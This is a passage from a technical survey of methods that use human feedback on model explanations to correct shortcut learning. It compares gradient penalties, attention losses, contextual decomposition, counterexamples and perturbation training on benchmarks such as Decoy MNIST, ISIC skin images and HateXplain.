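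The summed log-probabilities have the opposite weakness. With two classes, the sum's gradient is zero at $p = 0.5$, whatever the tag's weight, so the penalty misses images on the decision boundary, where a small change to the tag would flip the prediction. With more classes, the same happens when the model gives every class equal probability. This is probably a minor problem in practice, because the prediction loss pushes training examples away from the boundary and the penalty on other images still acts on the same weights. Two of the original experiments used two-class tasks, and the penalty worked in both.

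A very large penalty can also cause problems. On a two-dimensional problem with a small network, Ross found that when the penalty far outweighed the cross-entropy, training tended to produce areas of zero gradient, usually near the edge of the training data. Penalising second derivatives instead gave more sensible boundaries, but computing them exactly multiplies the amount of computation by the number of input values, which exceeds 150,000 per image in a typical photograph dataset.

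### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues used the same small network in every experiment, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On Decoy MNIST, penalising input gradients in the grey squares raised its accuracy on the shifted test set from 55% to 96%, which matched its accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits. The network could already learn the digits from these images, and the penalty kept it from relying on the squares instead.

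For a second test, they built a table with a known shortcut. Each of its 100 rows joined four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements of a breast tumour. One species of iris always went with one type of tumour, so either set of measurements could predict the label. Average accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. After the network was trained with a penalty on the flower measurements, removing them barely changed its accuracy.

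This dataset, called Iris-Cancer, also shows that whether a person objects to a model's reasoning can depend on which explanation they see. Input gradients pointed to the flower measurements. LIME found only one important feature, which came from the tumour data, so someone relying on LIME would have had no reason to object.

The third task used the tiny images that a network could classify from either the corners or the top row. They had 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true.

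As Ross and colleagues raised the penalty weight or the number of masks over the corners, the largest gradients moved gradually from the corners to the top row. Over a wide range of settings, the network used a mixture of the corner rule and the top-row rule. A lower attribution on a shortcut may therefore mean that the model has replaced only some of its reliance on the shortcut with something better.

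Masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed. When they covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masks over the corners instead lowered accuracy until the dataset was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four. When the intended rule is harder to learn than the shortcut, as it often will be, a correction may need more labelled data before it helps.

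Later tests of the same penalty had more mixed results. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, the penalty raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 63.9% to 92.2%, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 22.4% to 85.4%. On the ISIC skin images, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 51.7% to 63.0%, but average accuracy across groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. The penalised network had become insensitive to the relevant parts of the image as well as the marked parts.

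The same paper attributes part of this drop in performance to weight decay. The penalty controls the gradient only at the training images, so it needs strong weight decay to stop the gradient from changing quickly around them. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, including those the network needs to recognise a lesion. This explanation is plausible, so the weight decay term in the loss deserves as much attention as the gradient penalty. Comparisons between a penalised model and an ordinary one should use the same weight decay for both, because otherwise part of the difference may come from the weight decay.

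### Finding other rules without masks

Sometimes nobody can provide a mask, because the shortcut is hard to describe or nobody has noticed it. For these cases, Ross and colleagues proposed find-another-explanation, which trains a series of models and penalises each one for using the inputs that the previous models used most.

The first model trains normally, with an empty mask $A_0$. The program then computes the first model's input gradients on the whole training set and marks every input value whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest. Ross and colleagues often set $c$ to 0.67, which marked 2% to 5% of the values. The next model trains with a penalty on the marked values, and the mask grows after each round:

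$$A_{i+1} = A_i \cup M_c\left[\nabla_x f_{\theta_i}\right]$$

Here $f_{\theta_i}$ is the model from round $i$, and $M_c$ turns its gradients into a mask of zeros and ones. The procedure stops when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the model with the best explanations.

On the small colour images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing and had noisy explanations, as expected, because the data contain only two good rules. The researchers had to raise the penalty weight from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the last round, and they warn that a penalty this large could lower accuracy by itself. Retraining the network from new random weights had never revealed the second rule. Several training runs that agree on an explanation are therefore weak evidence that the data support no other.

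The procedure also worked on the two datasets with planted shortcuts. On Decoy MNIST, a single round of penalties brought accuracy back to the 96% baseline without anyone marking the grey squares. On Iris-Cancer, later models had lower training accuracy but higher accuracy on test data that lacked the flower measurements. But the last Decoy MNIST model had partly gone back to using the squares, so later models in the series are not always better. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high, while test accuracy was unstable.

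These results show that several quite different rules can fit the same training data almost equally well. Ross and colleagues suggest using the number of accurate models as a rough measure of how redundant a dataset is.

But that number can be far too low. In Ross's example, the data are points on a plane, with one class in the upper right quarter and the other in the lower left. A vertical line separates the classes perfectly, and so does a horizontal one. A normally trained network draws a diagonal line, which depends on both coordinates everywhere. The first mask then covers all the inputs, and the search ends after one model. The 2017 paper stated that the procedure has covered the space of possible models once the explanations stop changing. In the thesis a year later, Ross wrote only that it may have.

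Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, found the same blending in a larger example. They built a dataset with eight inputs and four rules, each using a different pair of inputs, and all four rules gave the right label on the training data. Logistic regression, which many people consider easy to interpret, scored 99% in training. On four test sets, each labelled by only one of the rules, it scored 70%, 75%, 61% and 49%. It had mixed almost all the rules together, as did decision trees and neural networks.

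Their solution trains all the models at the same time and penalises every pair for having similar input gradients:

$$\sum_{m} L_{\text{pred}}(\theta_m) + \lambda \sum_{a<b} \cos^2\left(\nabla_x f_{\theta_a}(x),\, \nabla_x f_{\theta_b}(x)\right)$$

The squared cosine is 0 when two gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point along the same line. It depends only on their directions, so two models can both use an input as long as they use it differently. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez used gradients of the log-odds because gradients of probabilities could become too small for the computer to represent. Four networks trained this way closely matched the four rules.

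The number of models must be chosen in advance, although setting it too high tends to show up as low training accuracy. The method is harder to apply to images. Two models can make their gradients point in different directions by using alternate pixels of the same object, or by having large gradients on pixels that never change in the data, and so satisfy the penalty without learning different rules. Ross and colleagues suggest first training another network to compress each image into a few meaningful variables, such as position and size, and then comparing gradients with respect to those variables.

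## Choosing the explanation method and the comparison with the human target

The gradient penalty uses the input gradient as the explanation and measures its distance from the human correction by squaring the gradient in the marked region. A developer can replace the input gradient with any differentiable attribution, and can compare the attribution with what a person marked in several other ways.

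### Gradient-based explanations

Input-times-gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient. For text, where a list of numbers encodes each word, the program sums the products over the list to get one score per word. Rao and colleagues note that in a network of ReLU units the result is each pixel's linear contribution to the output. Training on it takes about as much compute as the ordinary gradient penalty, since both need double backpropagation. But an input value of zero always gets a score of zero, so if the program stores black as zero, a penalty on a black hospital tag does nothing, however steep the gradient is there.

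Integrated gradients are normally too slow to compute at every training step. Rao and colleagues avoided this problem by using X-DNN, a network design for which a single backward pass gives the exact integral. They also tested B-cos networks, whose design pushes the weights to align with the input, so that the network itself provides a pixel-by-pixel breakdown of each prediction.

On photographs of everyday objects, a B-cos network had 71.7% of its attribution inside the boxes people had drawn after training, compared with at most 62.3% for an X-DNN and at most 55.8% for an ordinary network with input-times-gradient. The B-cos network also classified better, with an F1 score (which balances missed objects against false alarms) of 79.4%, against about 69% for the other two. But a developer who already has a trained model may not be able to switch to a new type of network.

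Grad-CAM works with ordinary convolutional networks. Schramowski and colleagues applied the squared penalty to Grad-CAM heatmaps, a method called RRR-G in the six-method comparison. The backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer, which makes training faster. In a B-cos network, Rao and colleagues found that guiding the attribution at the last layer was 2.1 times as fast as guiding it at the input. Guiding it at a middle layer was 1.7 times as fast and improved the input-level attributions about as much as guiding them directly.

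Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a problem when the shortcut is small or touches the object, because one heatmap cell can cover parts of both. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero. In the skin-lesion data, the coloured patches are evidence against cancer, so a network can rely on them heavily while the heatmap for "malignant" shows nothing there. A penalty on that heatmap would then have no effect.

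### Contextual decomposition and influence functions

Contextual decomposition works forward through the network. A person marks a group of pixels $S$, and the program splits the input to every layer into $\beta$, the part that comes from the group, and $\gamma$, the part that comes from everything else. A linear layer multiplies both parts by the same weights. At a ReLU unit, the version for image networks computes the output for $\beta$ alone and assigns the rest of the unit's actual output to $\gamma$. At the last layer, $\beta + \gamma$ equals the class score, and $\beta$ is the group's share of it.

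CDEP, the method of Rieger and colleagues, converts these scores to probabilities and penalises their absolute difference from a human target $t$, which is zero for a shortcut:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_i \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \rVert_1$$

Because the method gives a whole group of pixels one score, it can separate what pixels contribute alone from what they contribute together. Rieger and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with one colour per class in training and inverted colours in the test set. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so they penalised the scores of single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is still poor, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%.

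They also recommend CDEP for its low computational demands, since it needs no double backpropagation. But when they trained all of a small network on Decoy MNIST, CDEP was slower than the gradient penalty and used the most memory. An epoch took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with neither. CDEP saves computation when a developer freezes the early layers of a pretrained network, because training then needs no derivatives for those layers.

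Rieger and colleagues used CDEP this way on the ISIC skin images. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 with ordinary training and 0.89 with CDEP. Deleting the training images with patches gave 0.88, so CDEP was only slightly better than a much cruder fix. The gradient penalty scored 0.75, but this is weak evidence against it because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings.

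Influence functions estimate how a change to a training example would change the trained model. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues built a penalty from a simplified version in *Right for Better Reasons* (2021). The full formula includes the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. This matrix is impractically large for most models, so they replaced the inverse with the identity matrix. That leaves $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$, which measures how much a change to each pixel would alter the next training step. The penalty multiplies this by the input gradient, applies the mask and squares the result.

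Shao and colleagues report that test accuracy recovered in fewer epochs than with the gradient penalty, and that training on Decoy MNIST took 9 minutes instead of 7. However, their network had hidden layers of only 10 and 5 units. Friedrich and colleagues used larger networks and found the method slow and hard to optimise. They had to cap the loss to keep the gradients from exploding.

### Attention

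Attention weights require the least computation to train on in language models, because the forward pass already computes them and training needs only ordinary backpropagation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have several sets of these weights, called heads, in every layer, so the developer must choose which to train. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used one head in an upper layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. They used the attention weights from BERT's classification token to each word. The choice of head made little difference in the upper half of the network.

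By the upper layers, the position of "dull" also contains information from the surrounding words, so a weight on that position is not a weight on the word alone. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this. For each layer, it averages the attention matrices of all the heads, adds the identity matrix to represent the connection that carries each position past the layer unchanged, and rescales the rows to sum to 1. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers. The product estimates how much of each input word reaches each output position. Every step is differentiable, so a loss can use this estimate, but it doesn't include what the model does with the information.

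*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested whether training a model's attention changes its behaviour. The model answers questions about photographs by attending to regions that contain objects. The dataset was VQA-CP, in which the common answers differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to "What sport ...?" might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test. A model that ignores the picture and gives the usual answer from training will do badly.

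Without correction, the model scored 39.49%. Training its attention to rank the regions as people did gave 39.37%, while applying the same loss to gradients gave 46.73%. The researchers also hid regions one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.48 with these effects, compared with 0.10 for attention. Their explanation is that the layers after the attention step can ignore the region and answer from the question alone, and a loss on attention doesn't directly change those layers.

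### Scoring the distance

Let $e_i$ be the model's attribution for word $i$, $h_i$ the human target, $n$ the number of words and $H$ the set of words that a person highlighted. For the invented review "The plot was utterly dull", with "utterly" and "dull" highlighted, the target distribution is (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The table scores three attributions against it:

- Initial: (0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2)
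- Spread: (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5)
- Concentrated: (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.07, 0.90)

| Loss | Formula | Initial | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - h_i)^2$ | 0.104 | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| Absolute error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert e_i - h_i \rvert$ | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_i h_i \log (h_i / e_i)$ | 1.26 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{i \in H} \min\left(\frac{e_i}{\max_{j \notin H} e_j} - 1,\, 0\right)^2$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
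| HINT ranking loss | $\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{misranked}} \lvert e_j - e_i \rvert$ | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy loss | $-\sum_{i \in H} e_i^+ / \sum_i e_i^+$ | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.97 |

Lower is better for every loss. The spread attribution puts 30% of its weight on words the annotator did not highlight, while the concentrated one puts only 3% there. Squared error, absolute error and KL divergence are still lower for the spread attribution, because it divides the rest of its weight more evenly between the two highlighted words. The energy loss is lower for the concentrated one, and the order and ranking losses are the same for both.

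This result depends partly on the encoding. If the target is the raw highlights (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), the ranking reverses, and the concentrated attribution has a lower squared error (0.175) than the spread one (0.184).

Squared error barely penalizes a small amount of attribution left on a shortcut, because its derivative shrinks as the gap between the explanation and the human target closes. Absolute error keeps the same slope until the gap is zero.

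In the KL divergence, the terms for unhighlighted words are all zero, so the loss lowers those words' scores only because the attribution must sum to 1 and raising other scores lowers theirs. The loss becomes infinite if a highlighted word gets no attribution. In the concentrated example, its pull on "utterly" is about 13 times its pull on "dull". That difference is reasonable if the target records how many annotators chose each word, but not if the equal split is just a by-product of the encoding.

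The order loss is zero once every highlighted word scores above every unhighlighted one. The HINT ranking loss is similar but can also use finer human judgements. Selvaraju and colleagues had maps of where people looked when answering about 6% of the questions. They scored each region by dividing the average human attention inside it by the sum of the averages inside and outside. The model's score for a region was the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the numbers that describe the region. Human scores lie between 0 and 1 but gradients have no fixed range, so the researchers compared only the rankings. For every pair of regions in the wrong order, the loss adds the difference between the model's two scores.

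Most of HINT's improvement on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Accuracy on questions about numbers fell from 12.0% to 10.6%. The researchers didn't repeat the training with random maps, so some of the gain may not come from the human judgements. On image captioning, the explanations moved closer to the human target, but the standard caption score on shifted data rose only from 0.90 to 0.92.

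The energy loss of Rao and colleagues is the negative share of positive attribution that falls inside the human mask. It does not constrain how attribution spreads within the mask, which suits boxes because they usually contain some background. Because the loss is based on a ratio, a model can lower it without relying less on the shortcut. If a lung shadow inside the mask and a hospital tag outside it each have an attribution of 1, the share is 50%. Raising the shadow's attribution to 9 increases the share to 90%, even though the tag's attribution is still 1.

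Joshi and colleagues compared most of these losses on language models. The table gives accuracy on long film reviews for models trained on short ones, and F1 on a new collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The explanation method is input-times-gradient except in the attention rows.

| Loss | Long film reviews | New sentence pairs |
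|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Squared error | 90.0 | 54.2 |
| Absolute error | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Huber | 91.8 | 54.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 92.0 | 53.7 |
| KL divergence | 93.0 | 46.6 |
| Order loss | 84.5 | 55.3 |
| Squared error on attention | 95.8 | 48.6 |
| KL divergence on attention | 96.7 | 49.7 |

No loss was best on both tasks. The order loss came first on sentence pairs and last on film reviews, where its three runs varied widely. Attention failed on VQA-CP, but on the reviews it worked as well as input-times-gradient. It helped much less on sentence pairs, possibly because the relation between two sentences depends on how words combine, while single words often decide the sentiment of a review.

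Small differences in the table mean little. The Huber loss combines squared and absolute error, but at the setting Joshi and colleagues used, it is exactly half the squared error for scores between 0 and 1. The 1.8-point gap between the two losses on film reviews must therefore come from the halved penalty weight or from chance. Their formulas for cross-entropy and KL divergence are identical when the highlights are zeros and ones, yet the results on sentence pairs differ by 7 points, probably because the code normalises the attributions differently in the two cases. Anyone copying a loss from a paper should check both the formula and how the code scales the attributions.

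### Penalising wrong evidence and rewarding right evidence

A penalty on the shortcut and a reward for the relevant region miss different failures. Suppose we scale an X-ray's attributions so that the largest is 1, and the lung shadow and the hospital tag both score 1. A per-pixel cross-entropy inside the lung mask, one of the losses Rao and colleagues tested, is then zero, even though the model uses the tag as much as the lung. A penalty on the tag would be positive in this case, but it is zero for a model that uses neither the tag nor the lung. Only the prediction loss pushes such a model towards the lung.

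Some losses, such as the energy loss, increase with attribution outside the mask and decrease with attribution inside it. Absolute error against a 0/1 mask does too, but it also pushes the attribution of every pixel inside the mask towards the maximum. On waterbirds photographed on land, Rao and colleagues reached 56.1% accuracy with the energy loss and 51.1% with absolute error. When they reversed the masks and trained the model to recognise the background instead of the bird, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 58.8% with absolute error and to 62.8% with the energy loss.

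Rewards can also make a model use a feature more. Rieger and colleagues did this with a small network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In their data, Black and white defendants also differ in other respects, such as age. After ordinary training, the network wrongly flagged 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network barely changed these rates (44% and 23%). Training it to give more importance to race and its interactions with other features lowered them to 39% and 20%, with about the same accuracy. The correction allowed the network to use the other features differently for the two groups.

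The mask in Shao and colleagues is meant to combine both kinds of feedback, with 1 for a feature to avoid and −1 for a feature to favour. But the published loss squares the masked value, so −1 penalises a feature just as 1 does.

### Six methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues measured how these choices affect accuracy. The table gives percentages on test data where the shortcut doesn't work. The first row is for an untreated model trained on images that never had the grey squares, which is roughly the best a correction could achieve.

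| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No squares in training | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| Untreated | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty (RRR-G) | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Influence functions (RBR) | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

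The methods perform about equally well on the digits. On the clothing images, the gradient penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy, while Grad-CAM and CDEP recovered about two thirds of it. Those two also reached only about 90% accuracy on the training images, compared with 98.7% for a network trained without the squares, so the penalties seem to have made the clothing itself harder to learn. For Grad-CAM, the coarse heatmap is a likely cause, since clothes fill more of the frame than digits do and come closer to the squares in the corners.

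HINT's failure on the clothing images is not good evidence against rewards, or against the original HINT. Friedrich and colleagues replaced the ranking loss with the squared error between the Grad-CAM heatmap and a mask of the garment, which also penalises attribution outside the garment, including on the square. After training, the heatmap still highlighted 27.8% of the square, compared with 34.8% in the untreated model. The heatmap therefore still did not match the mask, which again suggests poor tuning.

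No method raised accuracy on the skin images, although several reduced the attribution on the patches. The test set excluded images with patches, so it was unlikely to show a gain. Influence functions lowered accuracy by 8 points and their results varied widely between runs, which is consistent with the team's difficulty in optimising them.

### Losses from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly recombines these parts. In ALIGN, Hong and colleagues train a masker alongside the classifier and use cross-entropy to compare Grad-CAM heatmaps with the learned mask. They alternate between updating the masker with the classifier fixed and updating the classifier with the masker fixed. They add the explanation loss only after a warm-up period, so that early, unreliable masks don't mislead the classifier.

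On animal photographs from four camera locations, adding the explanation loss raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points at three locations and lowered it by 2 points at the fourth. Hong and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence after removing the parts the explanation highlights. It rose from 31.2 to 51.7 at one location and fell from 60.6 to 44.3 at another. Their tests on unfamiliar photo collections check the model's behaviour, but without a known shortcut they can't show which cue the model stopped using.

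Eilertsen and colleagues tested their method, supervised rational attention, on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 English social media posts. It adds an auxiliary loss, the squared error between one head's attention and the words that at least half of the annotators highlighted. The loss applies only to posts that people labelled offensive or hateful, since the others have no highlights.

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Supervised rational attention |
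|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Overlap with human highlights (IoU F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

Plausibility improved fourfold, but the evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Sufficiency, which is the drop in confidence when only the highlighted words remain, improved, but removing those words affected the prediction slightly less than before. The paper's claim that the explanations are more faithful rests on sufficiency alone.

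Eilertsen and colleagues also tested the model on posts that mention identity groups. It got better at separating toxic posts about these groups from harmless posts that mention none (0.757 to 0.835 on a measure similar to AUC), but worse at telling toxic from harmless posts when both mention a group (0.762 to 0.714). A moderation filter that can't make the second distinction will remove harmless posts by or about minorities. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) keeps the attention loss but uses experts' highlights of moral content, such as harm or unfairness.

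Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, reran supervised rational attention with several other losses, using targets that give more weight to words that more annotators highlighted. With KL divergence, word overlap with the human highlights rose from 0.651 to 0.681, and the model's predicted probabilities came closer to the spread of annotators' labels, but accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.684. On Portuguese comments, accuracy rose from 0.904 to 0.909, but word overlap fell from 0.745 to 0.655.

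This comparison can't isolate the effect of the KL loss on explanations, because Muscato and colleagues changed the label loss at the same time. They also used only one random seed. For a fixed target, KL divergence and cross-entropy differ only by a constant, so they should train a model identically. Yet word overlap on the English posts was 0.681 with KL divergence and 0.474 with cross-entropy, so details of the code or chance probably account for much of the difference. Even targets made of random words gave an overlap of 0.635. Muscato and colleagues tested only on held-out posts from the same two datasets, so their results can't show whether a model has stopped relying on a shortcut.

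### Matching the loss to the correction

For a small shortcut with a clear outline, the gradient penalty is the best starting point. It did best on the clothing images and works with any differentiable model. For a large convolutional network, where double backpropagation through the whole model may take too much compute, a Grad-CAM penalty is a reasonable substitute if the shortcut is bigger than a cell of the heatmap and lies well away from the object. CDEP makes sense when the human objects to a combination of inputs or to the contribution of single pixels. Influence functions are hard to recommend because they were at best slightly ahead of the gradient penalty on the digits and much less stable on the skin images.

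The comparison should enforce only what the annotator meant to specify. The energy loss suits boxes around objects, though adding a direct penalty on any known shortcut closes the gap left by the loss's ratio. When people can say which regions matter more but not by how much, a ranking loss uses their ordering without requiring made-up exact targets. KL divergence suits targets built from several annotators' votes. For language models trained on one person's highlights, absolute error on input-times-gradient is a sensible default because it beat training without highlights on both tasks above.

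A loss on attention takes little enough compute to try first when the aim is to show moderators which words to look at. If the aim is to change what the model relies on, the developer should check that deleting the highlighted words changes the prediction before trusting the loss.

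## Training on altered inputs built from the corrections

A loss on attributions can't correct a shortcut that the attribution misses, as the input gradient did in the hospital-tag example. The alternative is to leave the explanation out of the loss and use the person's mark to choose which part of the input to change. A model that relies on the tag will then make mistakes on images whose tag has been changed, and the ordinary prediction loss will correct the model.

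### Counterexamples

Teso and Kersting call their version of this CAIPI. It starts from a small labelled dataset and a large pool of unlabelled examples, and repeats five steps:

1. Query: the program picks an example from the pool, usually one on which the current model is uncertain.
2. Explain: it shows the user the predicted label and the few words or image patches with the largest LIME scores. LIME samples at random, so the program runs it ten times and keeps the components that come up most often.
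3. Correct: the user fixes a wrong label or, if only the explanation is wrong, marks the components that should not count.
4. Generate: for each marked component, the program makes $c$ copies of the example with that component changed and the label kept. These are the counterexamples.
5. Refit: the program adds the example and its copies to the training data and trains the model again.

A user might mark "plot" in the invented review "The plot was utterly dull". With $c = 3$, the program could add three copies of the review that replace "plot" with "cast", "music" or "ending", each with a negative label.

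The replacement can be random, a fixed alternative, or the value from another training example of the same class. The last option can fail when a shortcut has the same value throughout a class. In Decoy MNIST, for example, a grey square taken from another picture of a 3 has the same shade, so the swap changes nothing. The recipe also alters only one marked component at a time. If two marked words carry the same shortcut, every copy still contains one of them, so it would be safer to change both together.

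CAIPI works with any classifier because it only needs the model's predictions. A decision tree, for example, has no gradient to penalise, but it can train on extra examples. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, Teso and Kersting show why the copies have the intended effect. Suppose two copies $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ of the same example both lie on the margin, the minimum score that a support vector machine requires for a correct classification. Their scores are then equal, so $w \cdot (\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2) = 0$. The copies differ only in the marked component, so its weight must be zero.

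On clothing images with grey squares, a small network trained without corrections scored 48% on the shifted test set. Adding one counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to 85%, the same as the gradient penalty. Schramowski and colleagues also report that accuracy on the training images fell from 97% to about 92%, as expected when a network can no longer rely on a perfect shortcut. Adding five counterexamples per image makes the training set six times as large, and here it did not improve test accuracy over adding three.

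The method needs a lot of feedback. Those results come from a simulated user who marked the whole square in every training image. In the six-method comparison, training on counterexamples required more masks than the gradient penalty did, and incomplete masks harmed it more than any of the other methods.

The effect of corrections also depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting tried CAIPI on the tiny colour images that a model can classify from either the corners or the top row. Counterexamples had little effect on a support vector machine with an L2 penalty, which tends to spread its weight over many features and so could keep using both rules. With an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero, the model relied more on the top row at first but shifted clearly towards the corners when the corrections favoured them.

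### Noise inside the mask

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, replace the fixed set of copies with a loss over every small change to the marked pixels:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y)$$

The first term is the prediction loss on the original input. In the second, the mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels, so the noise $\epsilon$ changes only those. The term is the highest prediction loss that any change of up to $\kappa$ per marked pixel can cause, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. Finding that maximum exactly is impractical in a deep network, so Heo and colleagues tried three substitutes:

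- Average noise adds random Gaussian noise to the marked pixels several times and averages the loss.
- Worst-case noise searches for the most harmful change. The program moves the marked pixels a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, trims any change larger than $\kappa$, and repeats this seven times. The search may miss the true maximum.
- Interval bounds give each marked pixel a range from $x - \kappa$ to $x + \kappa$ and carry the ranges through the network. The result is a range for each class score that is certain to contain the true value. The loss then uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. Heo and colleagues recommend this only for networks with fewer than four layers.

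The noise has to be large enough to erase the shortcut. Suppose a hospital tag has the value 1 in every pneumonia X-ray and 0 in every other. With $\kappa = 0.4$, the tag stays above 0.5 in the first group and below 0.5 in the second, so a model can still use it to predict the label. The two ranges meet only when $\kappa$ is at least 0.5. Similarly, on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, average accuracy with worst-case noise rose from 19.1% at $\kappa = 0.1$ to 62.5% at 1 and 74.6% at 2, but fell to 57.0% at 5.

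In this harder version, half of each image shows the digit and the other half shows a simple colour pattern that gives away the label. The halves swap sides at random. In the test set, the pattern matches a different digit from the one shown. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy for this dataset, the sugar-beet images and the ISIC skin images. The groups are the ten digits in this dataset, and healthy and infected leaves in the sugar-beet images. In the skin images, they are benign lesions with a patch, benign lesions without one, and malignant lesions. All figures are averages of three runs.

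| Training | Decoy MNIST, average | Worst | Plants, average | Worst | Skin, average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 | 71.3 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 72.4 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 60.2 |
| Average noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 76.3 | 64.5 | 77.1 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case noise | 67.6 | 51.4 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 76.6 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
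| Worst-case noise + gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |

On Decoy MNIST, no single method exceeded 75% average accuracy at any setting, while both combinations nearly solved the task. On the plant dataset, adding the gradient penalty to worst-case noise slightly lowered both figures, though by less than the variation between runs. Heo and colleagues' claim that the combined methods beat their parts on every dataset therefore isn't quite true.

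The plant results also favour the noise methods somewhat, because the test images again had overwritten backgrounds, which gave an advantage to models trained on altered backgrounds.

On skin images, worst-case noise with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but accuracy on malignant lesions fell from 79.6% to 70.4%. A clinic that used the model for screening would therefore miss more cancers. The worst-group figure improved because accuracy became more even across groups.

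Heo and colleagues also painted over the patches on benign images with a skin-like colour. After training with worst-case noise, accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2%, so the model still relied heavily on the patch. After training with interval bounds, it fell only from 98.5% to 81.6%. These figures vary by about 17 points between runs, but the difference is plausible, because interval bounds cover every change within the range, while the search for worst-case noise can miss some. Worst-group accuracy did not show this difference, as it was almost the same for both methods.

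Another test used about 600 photographs of six kinds of animal, with human-approved masks marking the irrelevant regions. An ordinary network scored 96.4% on the original photographs and 87.5% when the researchers added noise to the irrelevant regions. Training with the gradient penalty lowered these scores to 88.3% and 82.2%. Training with both worst-case noise and the gradient penalty gave 94.6% and 93.8%, a drop of only 0.8 points when noise was added.

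On the skin images, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training. Interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, and worst-case noise took 4.9 times as long. Adding the gradient penalty raised these to 3.5 and 7.0 times. For a small network, interval bounds with the gradient penalty therefore give most of the benefit in half the training time of worst-case noise with the penalty.

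### Why noise weakens with many irrelevant features

Random noise did poorly on the harder Decoy MNIST, and Heo and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. A linear model has to predict a number $y$ from $D + 1$ features. The first $D$ are irrelevant but happen to be exact copies of $y$ in the training data. The last is the true feature, which equals $y$ plus natural noise with variance $1/K$. Training adds independent random noise with variance 1 to each of the copies. The fitted weights are then

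$$w_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{true}} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

With $K = 10$ and one irrelevant copy, the true feature gets a weight of 10/11, or 0.91, and the correction has mostly worked. With a hundred copies, the true feature gets only 10/110, or 0.09, and the copies together get the other 0.91.

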